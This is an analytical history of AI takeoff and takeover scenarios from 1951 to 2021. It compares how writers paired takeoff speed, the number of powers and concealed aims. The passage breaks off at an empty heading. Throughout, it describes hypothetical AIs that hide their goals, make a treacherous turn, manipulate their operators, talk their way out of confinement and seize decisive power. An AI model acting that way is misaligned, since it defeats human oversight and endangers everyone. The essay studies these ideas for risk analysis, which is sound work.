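# How the fast-unipolar and slow-multipolar AI risk scenarios formed, 2008 to 2021

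## The two scenarios and the assumptions inside them

In writing on AI risk, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People have argued since at least 2008 about how long takeoff would last, how many actors would hold power at the end, and whether anyone would see the danger in time. By 2021, a newcomer would mostly have encountered two scenarios for how takeoff could end in catastrophe, each of which included assumed answers to all three questions.

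In the first scenario, one laboratory builds an AI that can improve its own design. The improved version is better at improving itself, and within hours or days it is more capable than every human institution. Its aims differ from the ones its builders wanted, but it hides this while they can still switch it off, then takes over the world all at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022), a blog summary of the debate, adds that in a sudden takeoff conventional wisdom would still be that transformative AI was thirty years away. The theory of how to give an AI safe goals would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever had the first AI would control the whole process.

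In the second scenario, many AI systems from many makers spread through the economy over years and take over the running of factories, companies and public services. Each generation is a little better than the last, and the systems go wrong in small ways that people notice and patch. Firms and governments keep deploying them because those that hold back fall behind, and at some point humans no longer steer anything important. In Alexander's account of a slow takeoff, people can see that something enormous is happening before it turns apocalyptic, so they have time to test weaker systems and bring governments on board. But he expected political and economic competition to decide the outcome, with "no real locus of control".

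The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held the founding debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, also list a live rematch in June 2011 and a 2013 ebook. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" in 2018 and "What failure looks like" in March 2019, and Daniel Kokotajlo published "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" five months later. At the end of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the subject in conversations hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

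Alexander concluded from the two scenarios that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on the capacity to steer governments and companies. This advice is sensible if slower takeoffs also involve more actors and are more visible. A slow takeoff with a single secretive winner would call for different advice, as would a fast one with fifty participants.

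### Six notions

Writers classify takeoffs by how long they last, but they use different cutoffs. Bostrom's book, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, sorts takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow. A three-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom and fast for them. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky's lightning takeoff could last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Defining a fast takeoff by its consequences, as one too short for other projects or institutions to respond, avoids some of these differences. People usually picture such a takeoff lasting minutes to weeks.

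Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, calls a takeoff continuous when AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress. His example of quick but continuous growth is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique for producing images. In 2014 GANs made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. This was quick by human standards, but each paper made small improvements on the one before and used more computing power, and no project leapt far ahead of the others.

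Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what people measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, all of society changes.

(Terminology note: many authors write "slow takeoff" when they mean a continuous one. Christiano, for instance, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* records the resulting confusion: its author long took "slow" to mean more calendar time, and weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be the shorter of the two, since the AI available at each stage helps to build the next.)

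A takeoff is local if the gains made during it stay within one system or project rather than spreading through the economy by sale, imitation or theft. Polarity describes how many actors hold decisive power afterwards. The outcome is unipolar if one does and multipolar if several do. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already named the extreme unipolar case a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy and controlling the major features of its territory. A singleton need not be a machine, so a world government would qualify.

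Locality and polarity are distinct, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose two rival states each seal off a laboratory, and the AI in both goes from human level to far beyond it in the same week. Both takeoffs are local, but the result is a world with two powers. Now suppose two countries trade freely and start level, but one's AI industry grows by 30 per cent a year and the other's by 20. After thirty years the first industry is about eleven times the size of the second, without a sudden jump in either country. Barnett gives a historical example. Rifles got slightly better each decade, with no surprising leap that he knows of, yet the nations rich enough to manufacture them had a large advantage over those that could not.

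A lead large enough to settle who rules is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a position of superiority that allows an agent complete world domination. What qualifies depends on the agent's situation, according to the entry, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An elevenfold lead in industry may or may not be large enough.

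Concealment means that an AI's unwanted aims stay hidden, either because nobody can read them, as when engineers train a system whose inner workings they don't understand, or because the AI hides them on purpose. Only deliberate concealment requires the AI to know that it is being watched and to plan around it.

Warning is evidence of danger that reaches people while they can still act on it. It requires both evidence and time to act, and either can be present without the other. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "warning shots" for cases in which people see and correct comparatively weak AI systems that seek power in unintended ways.

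Suppose a government builds AI in secret and takes two years to get from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it slow. The engineers see continuous progress, because each month's version is a bit better than the last, but everyone outside sees a jump on the day the government uses the AI. Rivals who don't know about the project can't respond to it, so the two years don't help them. The takeoff is local, but the outcome could still be unipolar or multipolar, since a second government may have been doing the same thing. We can't infer from the project's secrecy whether there is concealment in the sense above, because the AI's aims could be clear to the engineers. Any warning signs during the two years could have reached the engineers but not the country's parliament.

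Carlsmith separates a similar set of ideas: fast takeoff, discontinuous takeoff, concentrated takeoff (one actor ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else), intelligence explosion (AI-driven feedback loops produce explosive growth) and recursive self-improvement (one system repeatedly improves itself). He calls these "importantly distinct", and notes that a takeoff can be fast and still follow earlier trends, be spread over many actors and be driven by something other than feedback. Bostrom's hardware overhang is one such driver. If powerful computers are already plentiful when the right software arrives, AI ability can rise suddenly without any AI having improved itself.

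### Eight combinations

The two scenarios differ most visibly in their assumptions about speed, polarity and concealment. Each assumption can be simplified to two values. A takeoff is fast if it is too short for others to respond, and otherwise slow. Afterwards, either one actor holds decisive power or several do. The AI's unwanted aims either stay hidden until it is too late or are visible to people. These values give eight combinations, and it is not hard to imagine a catastrophe for each.

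| Speed | Power afterwards | Unwanted aims | A sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | One actor | Hidden | The first picture: a lone AI improves itself in days, conceals its goals and takes over |
| Fast | One actor | Visible | Engineers can read the AI's bad goal on their screens, and it outgrows them before they finish the meeting about it |
| Fast | Several | Hidden | A leaked design lets fifty firms run far-superhuman systems within a fortnight, with aims that none of the firms can read |
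| Fast | Several | Visible | After the same leak, everyone can see the systems chasing output at human expense, and no regulator can act in time |
| Slow | One actor | Hidden | A well-behaved AI helps its owner build a lead for ten years, then turns once no rival can stop it |
| Slow | One actor | Visible | An AI with well-documented bad aims runs a state that pulls steadily ahead, and the rest of the world cannot catch up |
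| Slow | Several | Hidden | Thousands of systems do their jobs faultlessly for years, and their real aims appear only after people depend on them |
| Slow | Several | Visible | The second picture: many systems spread through the economy, fail in plain sight and stay in use anyway |

The two scenarios correspond to the first and last rows. They differ on all three assumptions, so comparing only these two cannot show which assumption causes a difference in outcome. To see the effect of speed, one would compare the first row with the fifth, which differs from it only in speed.

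The table has no column for warning because authors usually infer it from the other columns, and that inference also needs checking. The second and seventh rows help because they separate time from evidence. In the second row people have ample evidence but no time, and in the seventh they have years but no evidence. The two main scenarios don't separate them, since people have neither in the fast-unipolar scenario and some of each in the slow-multipolar one.

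Other writers have made similar grids. The wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares the scenarios of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Hanson by whether the world changes a great deal beforehand, whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether there is a discontinuity and whether one project can win. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the world does not change much beforehand, there is a discontinuity and one project can win. Christiano's scenario is the opposite on all three. Kokotajlo's scenario agrees with Christiano's on prior change and discontinuity, but one project can still win. The table has no column for concealment. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, sorted seven published scenarios by speed, number of AIs and type of misalignment.

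Giving each assumption only two values is crude. The secret two-year project falls between fast and slow, and an AI's aims might be visible only to specialists. The grid also doesn't imply that its eight rows are equally likely. There may be a good reason why nobody writes about a particular row, but somebody should be able to state it.

### Argued, stipulated, inherited

A text can pair two assumptions in three ways. The pairing is argued if the author gives a premise that makes one assumption depend on the other, stipulated if a definition contains both, and inherited if the author repeats both from earlier writers without giving a reason.

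Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is more likely to end with many actors. If companies develop the AI commercially, they will probably license out copies, and a slow takeoff might also give competitors enough time to catch up. These premises are separate. If a military programme builds the AI, the licensing premise no longer applies, but competitors might still have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also say that a world with many actors is less exposed to a treacherous turn, Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates while weak and strikes once it is strong enough. This means an AI's hidden aims would do less harm in such a world, but whether they would be harder to hide is a separate question.

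Definitions can join assumptions less noticeably. Barnett defines continuity by extrapolation from past progress, then adds, "That is, there is no point at which a single project lunges forward". These are two separate conditions. If every laboratory made the same enormous leap in the same month, progress would break the trend, but no single project would have lunged ahead. The definition therefore links the shape of the curve to the spread of the gains. It does not settle polarity, because Barnett also says that one nation or company might still gain a large advantage in a continuous takeoff. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) later compiled a taxonomy of what people meant by "takeoff". The definitions differed on both the shape of the curve and whether the dynamics were local or global.

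Carlsmith reports that some people assume existential risk from AI requires some combination of the five features on his list, "perhaps because of the emphasis in the previous literature". He disagrees, and assumes none of the five in his own argument.

The test can be applied to an invented sentence: "The takeoff will last a weekend, and a single AI will rule the world at the end of it." This sentence pairs speed with polarity and gives no reason, so the pairing is inherited. If the author adds "because no rival can copy the leader's work in a weekend", the pairing is argued, and a reader can ask how long copying takes or whether a rival was only two days behind to begin with. If the author had instead written a page earlier, "I use 'takeoff' to mean one AI leaving all others behind in a matter of days", the pairing would be stipulated, because the definition includes both the speed and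 the single leader. The author would not yet have given any evidence that a fast takeoff would have one leader.

The test shows whether a text argues for its pairing or inherits it. It doesn't show whether the pairing is correct, since inherited pairings can be right and arguments can rest on bad premises. Authors may also leave out their reasons for brevity and cite an earlier text that gives them. The reader can then check whether that text's premise still holds in the new setting.

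One argument for the fast-unipolar scenario is that a fast takeoff produces one winner because rivals have no time to catch up. This doesn't imply that a slow takeoff produces many winners, since rivals with plenty of time may still fail to catch up. The slow-multipolar scenario therefore needs a separate premise for its many actors, such as the licences and competitors in Cotton-Barratt and Ord.

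## Before 2008: one self-improving machine

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should then expect them to take control. He wrote "machines" in the plural and left open whether they would act together. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes this passage and others from 1863 to 1993. The passages combine speed, number of machines and secrecy in more ways than the two later scenarios do.

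### Good's explosion

Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, supplied the mechanism that later writers relied on. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument from there takes only a few lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

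1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than the people who built it.
3. So it can design a better machine than they could, and their best was the ultraintelligent machine itself.
4. The successor is a better designer again, and the process repeats.
5. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It leaves human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make.

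The fourth step needs an extra premise, because improvements may get harder to find as the designers get better. If the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years. But if the task gets harder as fast as the designers improve, each generation still takes a year, and there is no explosion. Good's argument doesn't establish which of these to expect, or how many ultraintelligent machines there would be. Ten laboratories could each own one, or the first machine could design others for everybody.

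Good attached a condition to the last step, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is strange because the instructions for controlling the machine are supposed to come from the machine, which could use them to hide its aims. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the paragraph nearly always drop this condition, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat adds that Good's long-time assistant remembered him later changing his mind about the explosion.

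Good came closer to this worry in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces. Some people had proposed switching off the power if a machine tried to take over. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and pick older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, then imprisoned or executed. Good describes a single machine with concealed aims, but it takes over through staffing decisions, and the takeover would presumably take years.

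In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected "explosive" progress, by which he meant far faster than any science had ever seen, with medicine making giant strides every month. He also thought it desirable that there should sooner or later be only one machine, under United Nations control, but his reason was that several might come into conflict, not that progress would be fast. If America and Russia built the first two, he guessed that the machines would hold a summit conference by satellite and presumably decide to connect themselves together. He added that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several.

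In a 1966 text that lukeprog quotes at length, Cade described a slow route to a single power. Cade argued that a nation led by a superior machine intelligence would rise to world domination. Other nations would have to hand control to their own machines or be dominated by those that had, until one supreme authority ruled the whole Earth. The argument requires an arms race and pressure to give the machine unrestricted data, but not a self-improving machine. Its premises are about competition between states, and they would work about as well over thirty years as over three. Both the fast and slow versions of rule by one machine were therefore in print more than forty years before the 2008 debate.

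### Vinge's many routes

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four ways such intelligence could arise. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large computer network together with its users might "wake up". Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, and biologists might improve the human brain directly. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

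Only the first route leads naturally to a single machine. In the third, the superhuman beings are people with better equipment, and there could be very many of them. Vinge thought this kind of route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably easier than pure AI but not clearly safer. One of his reviewers had pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which would make them as hard to count as Good's closely connected machines.

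Vinge was less open-minded about speed. Since the event involves an intellectual runaway, he expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, "or a day or two", afterwards. He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers, who had just been tweaking some parameters. But he also listed symptoms that people should see beforehand, such as automation replacing higher and higher level jobs, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever more quickly. The idea of the event would become familiar as it approached, though the event itself might still come as a great surprise. In this essay, a sudden takeoff comes after years of visible change. The later fast-unipolar scenario usually leaves out those years, though Vinge's reasoning about the runaway doesn't require that.

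Vinge argues that nobody can stop the development because of competition. Every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The many actors in this argument are racing before the singularity, and Vinge does not infer from the race how many powers will be left afterward, though Cade did draw an inference of that sort. In the slow-multipolar scenario, the same pressure instead explains why firms keep deploying systems that visibly go wrong.

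Vinge returned to competition when he argued against confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines under rules or in physical isolation and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, enough time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that people competing with one another would favour the rivals.

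The helpful advice is deliberate concealment, since the prisoner gives it for a reason the masters don't see. But the argument depends on how fast the machine thinks, not on how long takeoff lasts. A machine that took fifty years to reach that speed would be just as hard to keep in the house.

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early work appeared through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit later renamed MIRI. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote a near-book-length design document for AI that reliably benefits people. He took the word "conservative" from engineering. A conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative structural design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He accordingly listed the assumptions that would make a designer's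 job easy beside the ones a careful designer should plan for. These are the entries that bear on the later scenarios:

| Subject | Easier assumption | Assumption to design for |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months or years to reach transhuman ability | Weeks or hours to reach superintelligence |
| Hidden aims | People can observe the AI's thinking | The thinking is opaque, and the AI would probably succeed in hiding unfriendly thoughts if it tried |
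| Number | A single AI | Many different AIs with different goals |
| Power | The AI needs human cooperation | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Second chances | Someone can pull the plug | The first version must contain no unrecoverable errors |

The right-hand column combines "fast", "hidden" and "several", which matches neither of the two scenarios that later became standard. Yudkowsky treated these as separate conditions for a design to survive, not as a prediction that they would occur together. A design that survives all of them should survive any milder mixture. The row on number may surprise readers who know only the later scenarios. He counted many AIs as the harder case, because one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity.

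Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single "seed" AI, built to improve itself, which becomes superintelligent and reaches nanotechnology about as quickly as physics allows. The first such AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He called this a direct consequence of the maximum speed of self-improvement, so he argued, if only briefly, that speed would lead to a single winner.

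The argument depends on an unstated assumption that the first project is far enough ahead of the second. If takeoff lasts a week and the second project is a month behind, the first AI finishes before the second starts. If takeoff lasts ten weeks and the lead is still a month, the second AI starts while the first is less than halfway through, and it is no longer obvious that the first controls everything.

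Yudkowsky gave another reason for concentrating on the extreme case, which holds even if that case is unlikely. A traffic-control AI puts a few million lives at stake and an AI with nanotechnology puts billions, so on a strict calculation a 0.1 per cent chance of the second should weigh as much as certainty of the first. He didn't fully endorse the arithmetic, and he said separately that he thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. But anyone who chooses topics this way will write mostly about fast takeoffs and powerful single machines even while assigning them modest probabilities, and readers could easily mistake the amount of attention for a forecast.

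Concealment has a smaller role in the document. According to the table, an AI would probably succeed in hiding its thoughts *if it tried*, but the table gives no reason to expect it to try. Yudkowsky regarded selfishness as a product of evolution that an AI would not automatically share, and titled one section "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity". He hoped that a single Friendly machine would act as a "Transition Guide", develop dangerous technologies safely and see humanity through the transition. He distinguished having absolute physical power from ruling like a human dictator.

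In 2002 Yudkowsky explored whether a person could keep an AI confined by running two role-plays, now known as the AI-box experiments. In each, he played an AI that could communicate only by text, and a volunteer who believed he could keep such an AI contained played the gatekeeper. Both gatekeepers let him out, and the players kept the conversations secret. Two games with hand-picked opponents and no transcripts are weak evidence of how often an AI would succeed. If a person can stand in for the AI, the games count against the claim that no argument could ever persuade a determined guard. They provide little evidence about whether an AI could hide its aims, because the gatekeepers knew from the start that it wanted to get out.

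Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", drafted some years before its publication in 2008, brought the first-mover argument to a wider audience. He argued that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement could settle the outcome, because a hostile one could wipe out humanity and a Friendly one could prevent hostile successors. He therefore preferred to plan for a case in which the first AI must be Friendly, rather than one in which a majority of good AIs restrains the rest.

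The chapter also describes an AI that behaves well in development and badly later. Its builders train it to value human happiness by showing it pictures of smiling faces, and in the laboratory it seems to have learned the right thing. Once it is powerful enough to rearrange matter, it fills space with tiny molecular smiley faces. The AI had the same goal throughout, but in every laboratory situation that goal led to the same behavior as the intended one. The concealment is accidental, because the AI isn't waiting for a chance to act and its builders simply can't read its goals. The error shows only as the AI gains power, and if that happens quickly, there is no intermediate stage at which the builders could notice the problem and fix it.

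### Singletons and uploads

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom also thought the last stage might be sudden, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years", because getting from the technology of the time to human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. His essay on the singleton, from the middle of the same decade, was about the number of powers rather than speed, and it did not specify how a singleton would arise. The single decision-maker could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a dominant machine, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. It might end arms races and other wasteful competition between states, or it might lock in a terrible regime. None of this depends on speed, so the claim that a fast takeoff produces a singleton needs a separate argument.

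Robin Hanson had meanwhile described a future with very many actors. His 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First" supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software before anyone works out how to write an AI from scratch. An upload can do a person's job, and copying it costs little more than the hardware it runs on. Hanson reasoned that copies would multiply until competition between them drove wages down to roughly the cost of running one more copy. Wages would fall this far even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, because the descendants of the few who agreed would soon make up most of the population.

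The change could still be quick, since the number of workers would grow as fast as factories could build computers. Hanson combined rapid growth with many actors because he saw the valuable thing as a mind that anyone with hardware could run, whose owners would have an interest in selling more of its labour. His argument depends on ownership and trade surviving the transition. Unwanted machine aims play little part in it, because uploads would start out with ordinary human motives.

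Hanson and Yudkowsky knew each other's views well before 2008. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's singularity for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, where both Vinge and Yudkowsky posted in the thread. Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky could take for granted that machines would eventually do human intellectual work and that growth would then be far faster than anything in economic history. Yudkowsky's argument also drew on Good's loop, which he later quoted at the start of his technical treatment of the intelligence explosion, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Hanson's described an economy in which workers can be copied and firms trade. Neither argument required an AI that lies to its makers, and their 2008 debate was mainly about whether the gains would stay inside one project.

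## Bostrom's 2014 argument from speed to a single winner

Six years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Bostrom treated the speed of takeoff and the number of winners as separate questions in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 4 he considered how long an AI would take to get from human level to far beyond it, and in chapter 5 whether the first project to reach that level would end up ruling the world. Chapter 11 is about worlds in which several powers remain.

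Bostrom's slow, moderate and fast takeoffs differ only in how long they last, from minutes to centuries. These definitions don't specify how many projects take part, so he needed an argument to connect speed to a single winner. The LessWrong wiki page *AI takeoff* instead defines a hard takeoff as an increase in capability that is both fast and local, which rules out a hard takeoff spread over many projects.

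### Effort and difficulty

Chapter 4 is built on one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so if both double, the rate stays the same. This equation is true by definition, as *Superintelligence 6* notes, so any forecast has to come from how the two quantities change around human level.

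Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to depend on the path. Organisations are hard to improve and work on human timescales, so he didn't expect them to produce anything faster than a slow takeoff. The first brain emulation (Hanson's upload) would need an industrial-scale scanning effort, but programmers could then improve it by adjusting software. Recalcitrance would therefore drop sharply at human level, then rise again once they had made the easy improvements.

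Bostrom described several ways recalcitrance might fall for AI. Programmers might lack one key insight for years, and the AI might jump well past human level when they find it. Or an AI might quickly acquire content, meaning the knowledge it works with. He imagined a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Developers might also add hardware. A program that runs on a PC could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars, though one that already needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale.

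Participants in the 2014 reading group doubted that these reserves would still be there. One asked why an AI that could read so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Another suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use text at all, but conceded that the sudden jump in reading ability would then need explaining. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, makes a related objection. It argues that the speed at which a finished AI absorbs a library is little evidence of how quickly researchers can design the next AI, and that Bostrom's arguments are therefore circular.

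Bostrom also expected optimization power to rise, in two phases. In the first, most of the effort to improve the system comes from outside it. Once an AI shows promise, researchers work harder and investors buy more computers. The second begins at what he called the crossover, when the AI itself starts to contribute most of the effort. From then on, any gain in the AI's ability also increases the effort that goes into the next improvement.

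What follows depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI does all the work on itself and its effort is proportional to its intelligence:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two cancel out and intelligence rises in a straight line.
- If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last. On paper, intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time.

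Researchers are still working on this mathematics. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth of the last kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also emphasizes how long each pass through the feedback loop takes, which Bostrom's relation leaves out.

Katja Grace, the researcher who ran the reading group, found the crossover the hardest part to accept. She imagined Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, Google saves 0.05 per cent of that time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is tiny because Google makes very few of its own inputs. She also looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and technical progress. This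 is weak evidence about AI, since it covers one technology chosen for convenience, but it does count against the assumption that a surge in funding reliably speeds up progress.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes a different doubt from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He suspected that intelligence might run into "a kind of wall" as problems become exponentially more complex. In Bostrom's relation, recalcitrance would then rise steeply at the point where his argument requires it to stay low.

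Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

### Four premises

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised chapter 5 for the reading group, and her summary shows that Bostrom's route from takeoff speed to a decisive strategic advantage, and from there to a singleton, needs about four premises:

1. The leading project in a technology race is usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next one.
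2. The takeoff is short enough, compared with that lead, for the leader to be far ahead when it finishes.
3. Rivals can't close the gap in the meantime.
4. The leader uses its advantage to form a singleton.

Bostrom supported the first premise with a table of "strategically significant technology races", mostly bomb and space projects. The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The United States put a satellite in orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. But these were a handful of state programmes with strong reasons for secrecy. Grace suggested looking instead at the gaps between modern software projects, where engineers change employers and take ideas with them. If those gaps are typically a few weeks, the first premise is much weaker for AI.

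The second premise is about a ratio. For example, suppose two projects have identical takeoffs, each multiplying an AI's ability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate, and the leader starts six months before its rival.

| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is when the leader finishes | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 25 weeks away from starting | At least 1,000 times |
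| One year | Halfway through | About 32 times |
| Twenty years | 97.5 per cent of the way through | About 1.2 times |

The leader's advantage is 1,000 raised to the ratio of the lead to the length of the takeoff. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but any large number gives the same pattern. In a one-year takeoff, a two-week lead would make the front-runner only about 1.3 times as able as its rival, so a moderate takeoff can produce either one winner or several.

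In Bostrom's example of an accelerating takeoff, the leader needs nine months to reach the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind reaches the crossover three months after the leader has finished. Two projects can therefore be in takeoff at the same time and still end up very unequal.

### Could rivals keep up?

In the table, the rival neither copies the leader nor benefits from its discoveries. Bostrom knew this was a significant assumption, and he listed the spread of ideas among the factors that would affect the gap. He also admitted that a surprising breakthrough would set off intense research around the world, some of which might go into competing projects. The breakthrough could therefore raise everyone else's optimization power as well as the leader's. Grace similarly argued that most of the leader's improvement before the crossover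 comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly.

Bostrom argued that even a rival who closely monitored the leader might need months to switch to the leader's approach. A participant called Larks couldn't see why, since someone with access to the leader's code could just run it. Years later, another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that the rival may take a while to accept that its own approach is losing, and that the code may depend on the leader's particular computers. Either delay could give the leader some weeks or months, which would be more than enough if takeoff lasted a week but would hardly matter if it lasted twenty years.

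In a 2014 response that Brundage quotes, Hanson rejected the idea that one project could get far ahead of the others. He thought intelligence was just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He expected innovations in separate modules to come from many places, with no single project making most of them.

In a guest section of Grace's post, Christiano made an economic version of this objection. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless the technology is good enough to outweigh the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world,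 which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

A participant called diegocaleiro replied that this requirement was too strong. A project might only need to overpower the right part of the economy, such as the world's armies, or it could steal what others produce. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. (Starting from a billion dollars, it would yield ten trillion, roughly an eighth of world output at the time.) He also thought a firm getting rich with AI was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with robbing everyone else.

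But Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. *Book review*, a 2014 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, takes the same position. Its author attributed nearly all of his disagreement with Bostrom about winner-take-all outcomes to their disagreement about speed. He also suspected that readers who expected one winner after a *slow* takeoff would wish Bostrom had analysed that case in more detail. These critics therefore disputed the speed more than the step from speed to a single winner.

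### Would the leader take over?

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton. The United States, for example, had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not use it to conquer the world. Larks illustrated one reason for the difference, risk aversion. The United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of global hegemony and a 50 per cent chance of destruction, but an AI that cared only about the average result might accept it if the resources of the whole reachable universe were at stake.

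The participants disagreed about whether the American monopoly had been a decisive advantage. One thought the United States could have destroyed Soviet cities faster than the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered anyway. Grace added that the United States made up a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it much harder to do the same.

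An AI's owners might also sell it. In one of Grace's examples, a company sells modified copies of its AI to many organisations, and each copy pursues its buyer's goals. The company's AI then does most of the world's work, but no single agent is in charge. She compared an owner deciding whether to sell to a lone inventor of writing, who probably should not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power.

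Even an AI willing to seize power would need time to do it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that new weapons require physical experiments, factories, raw materials and permits, and that being smarter doesn't make concrete set faster. A commenter replied with Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders custom proteins by mail and builds self-replicating nanotechnology within days. The author answered that a parcel of protein is very small and that scaling it up would require laboratories. This dispute affects the fourth premise more than the second, because if conquest takes two years, a rival six months behind may complete its own takeoff before the leader can stop it, however short the leader's takeoff was.

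### Many racers, one prize

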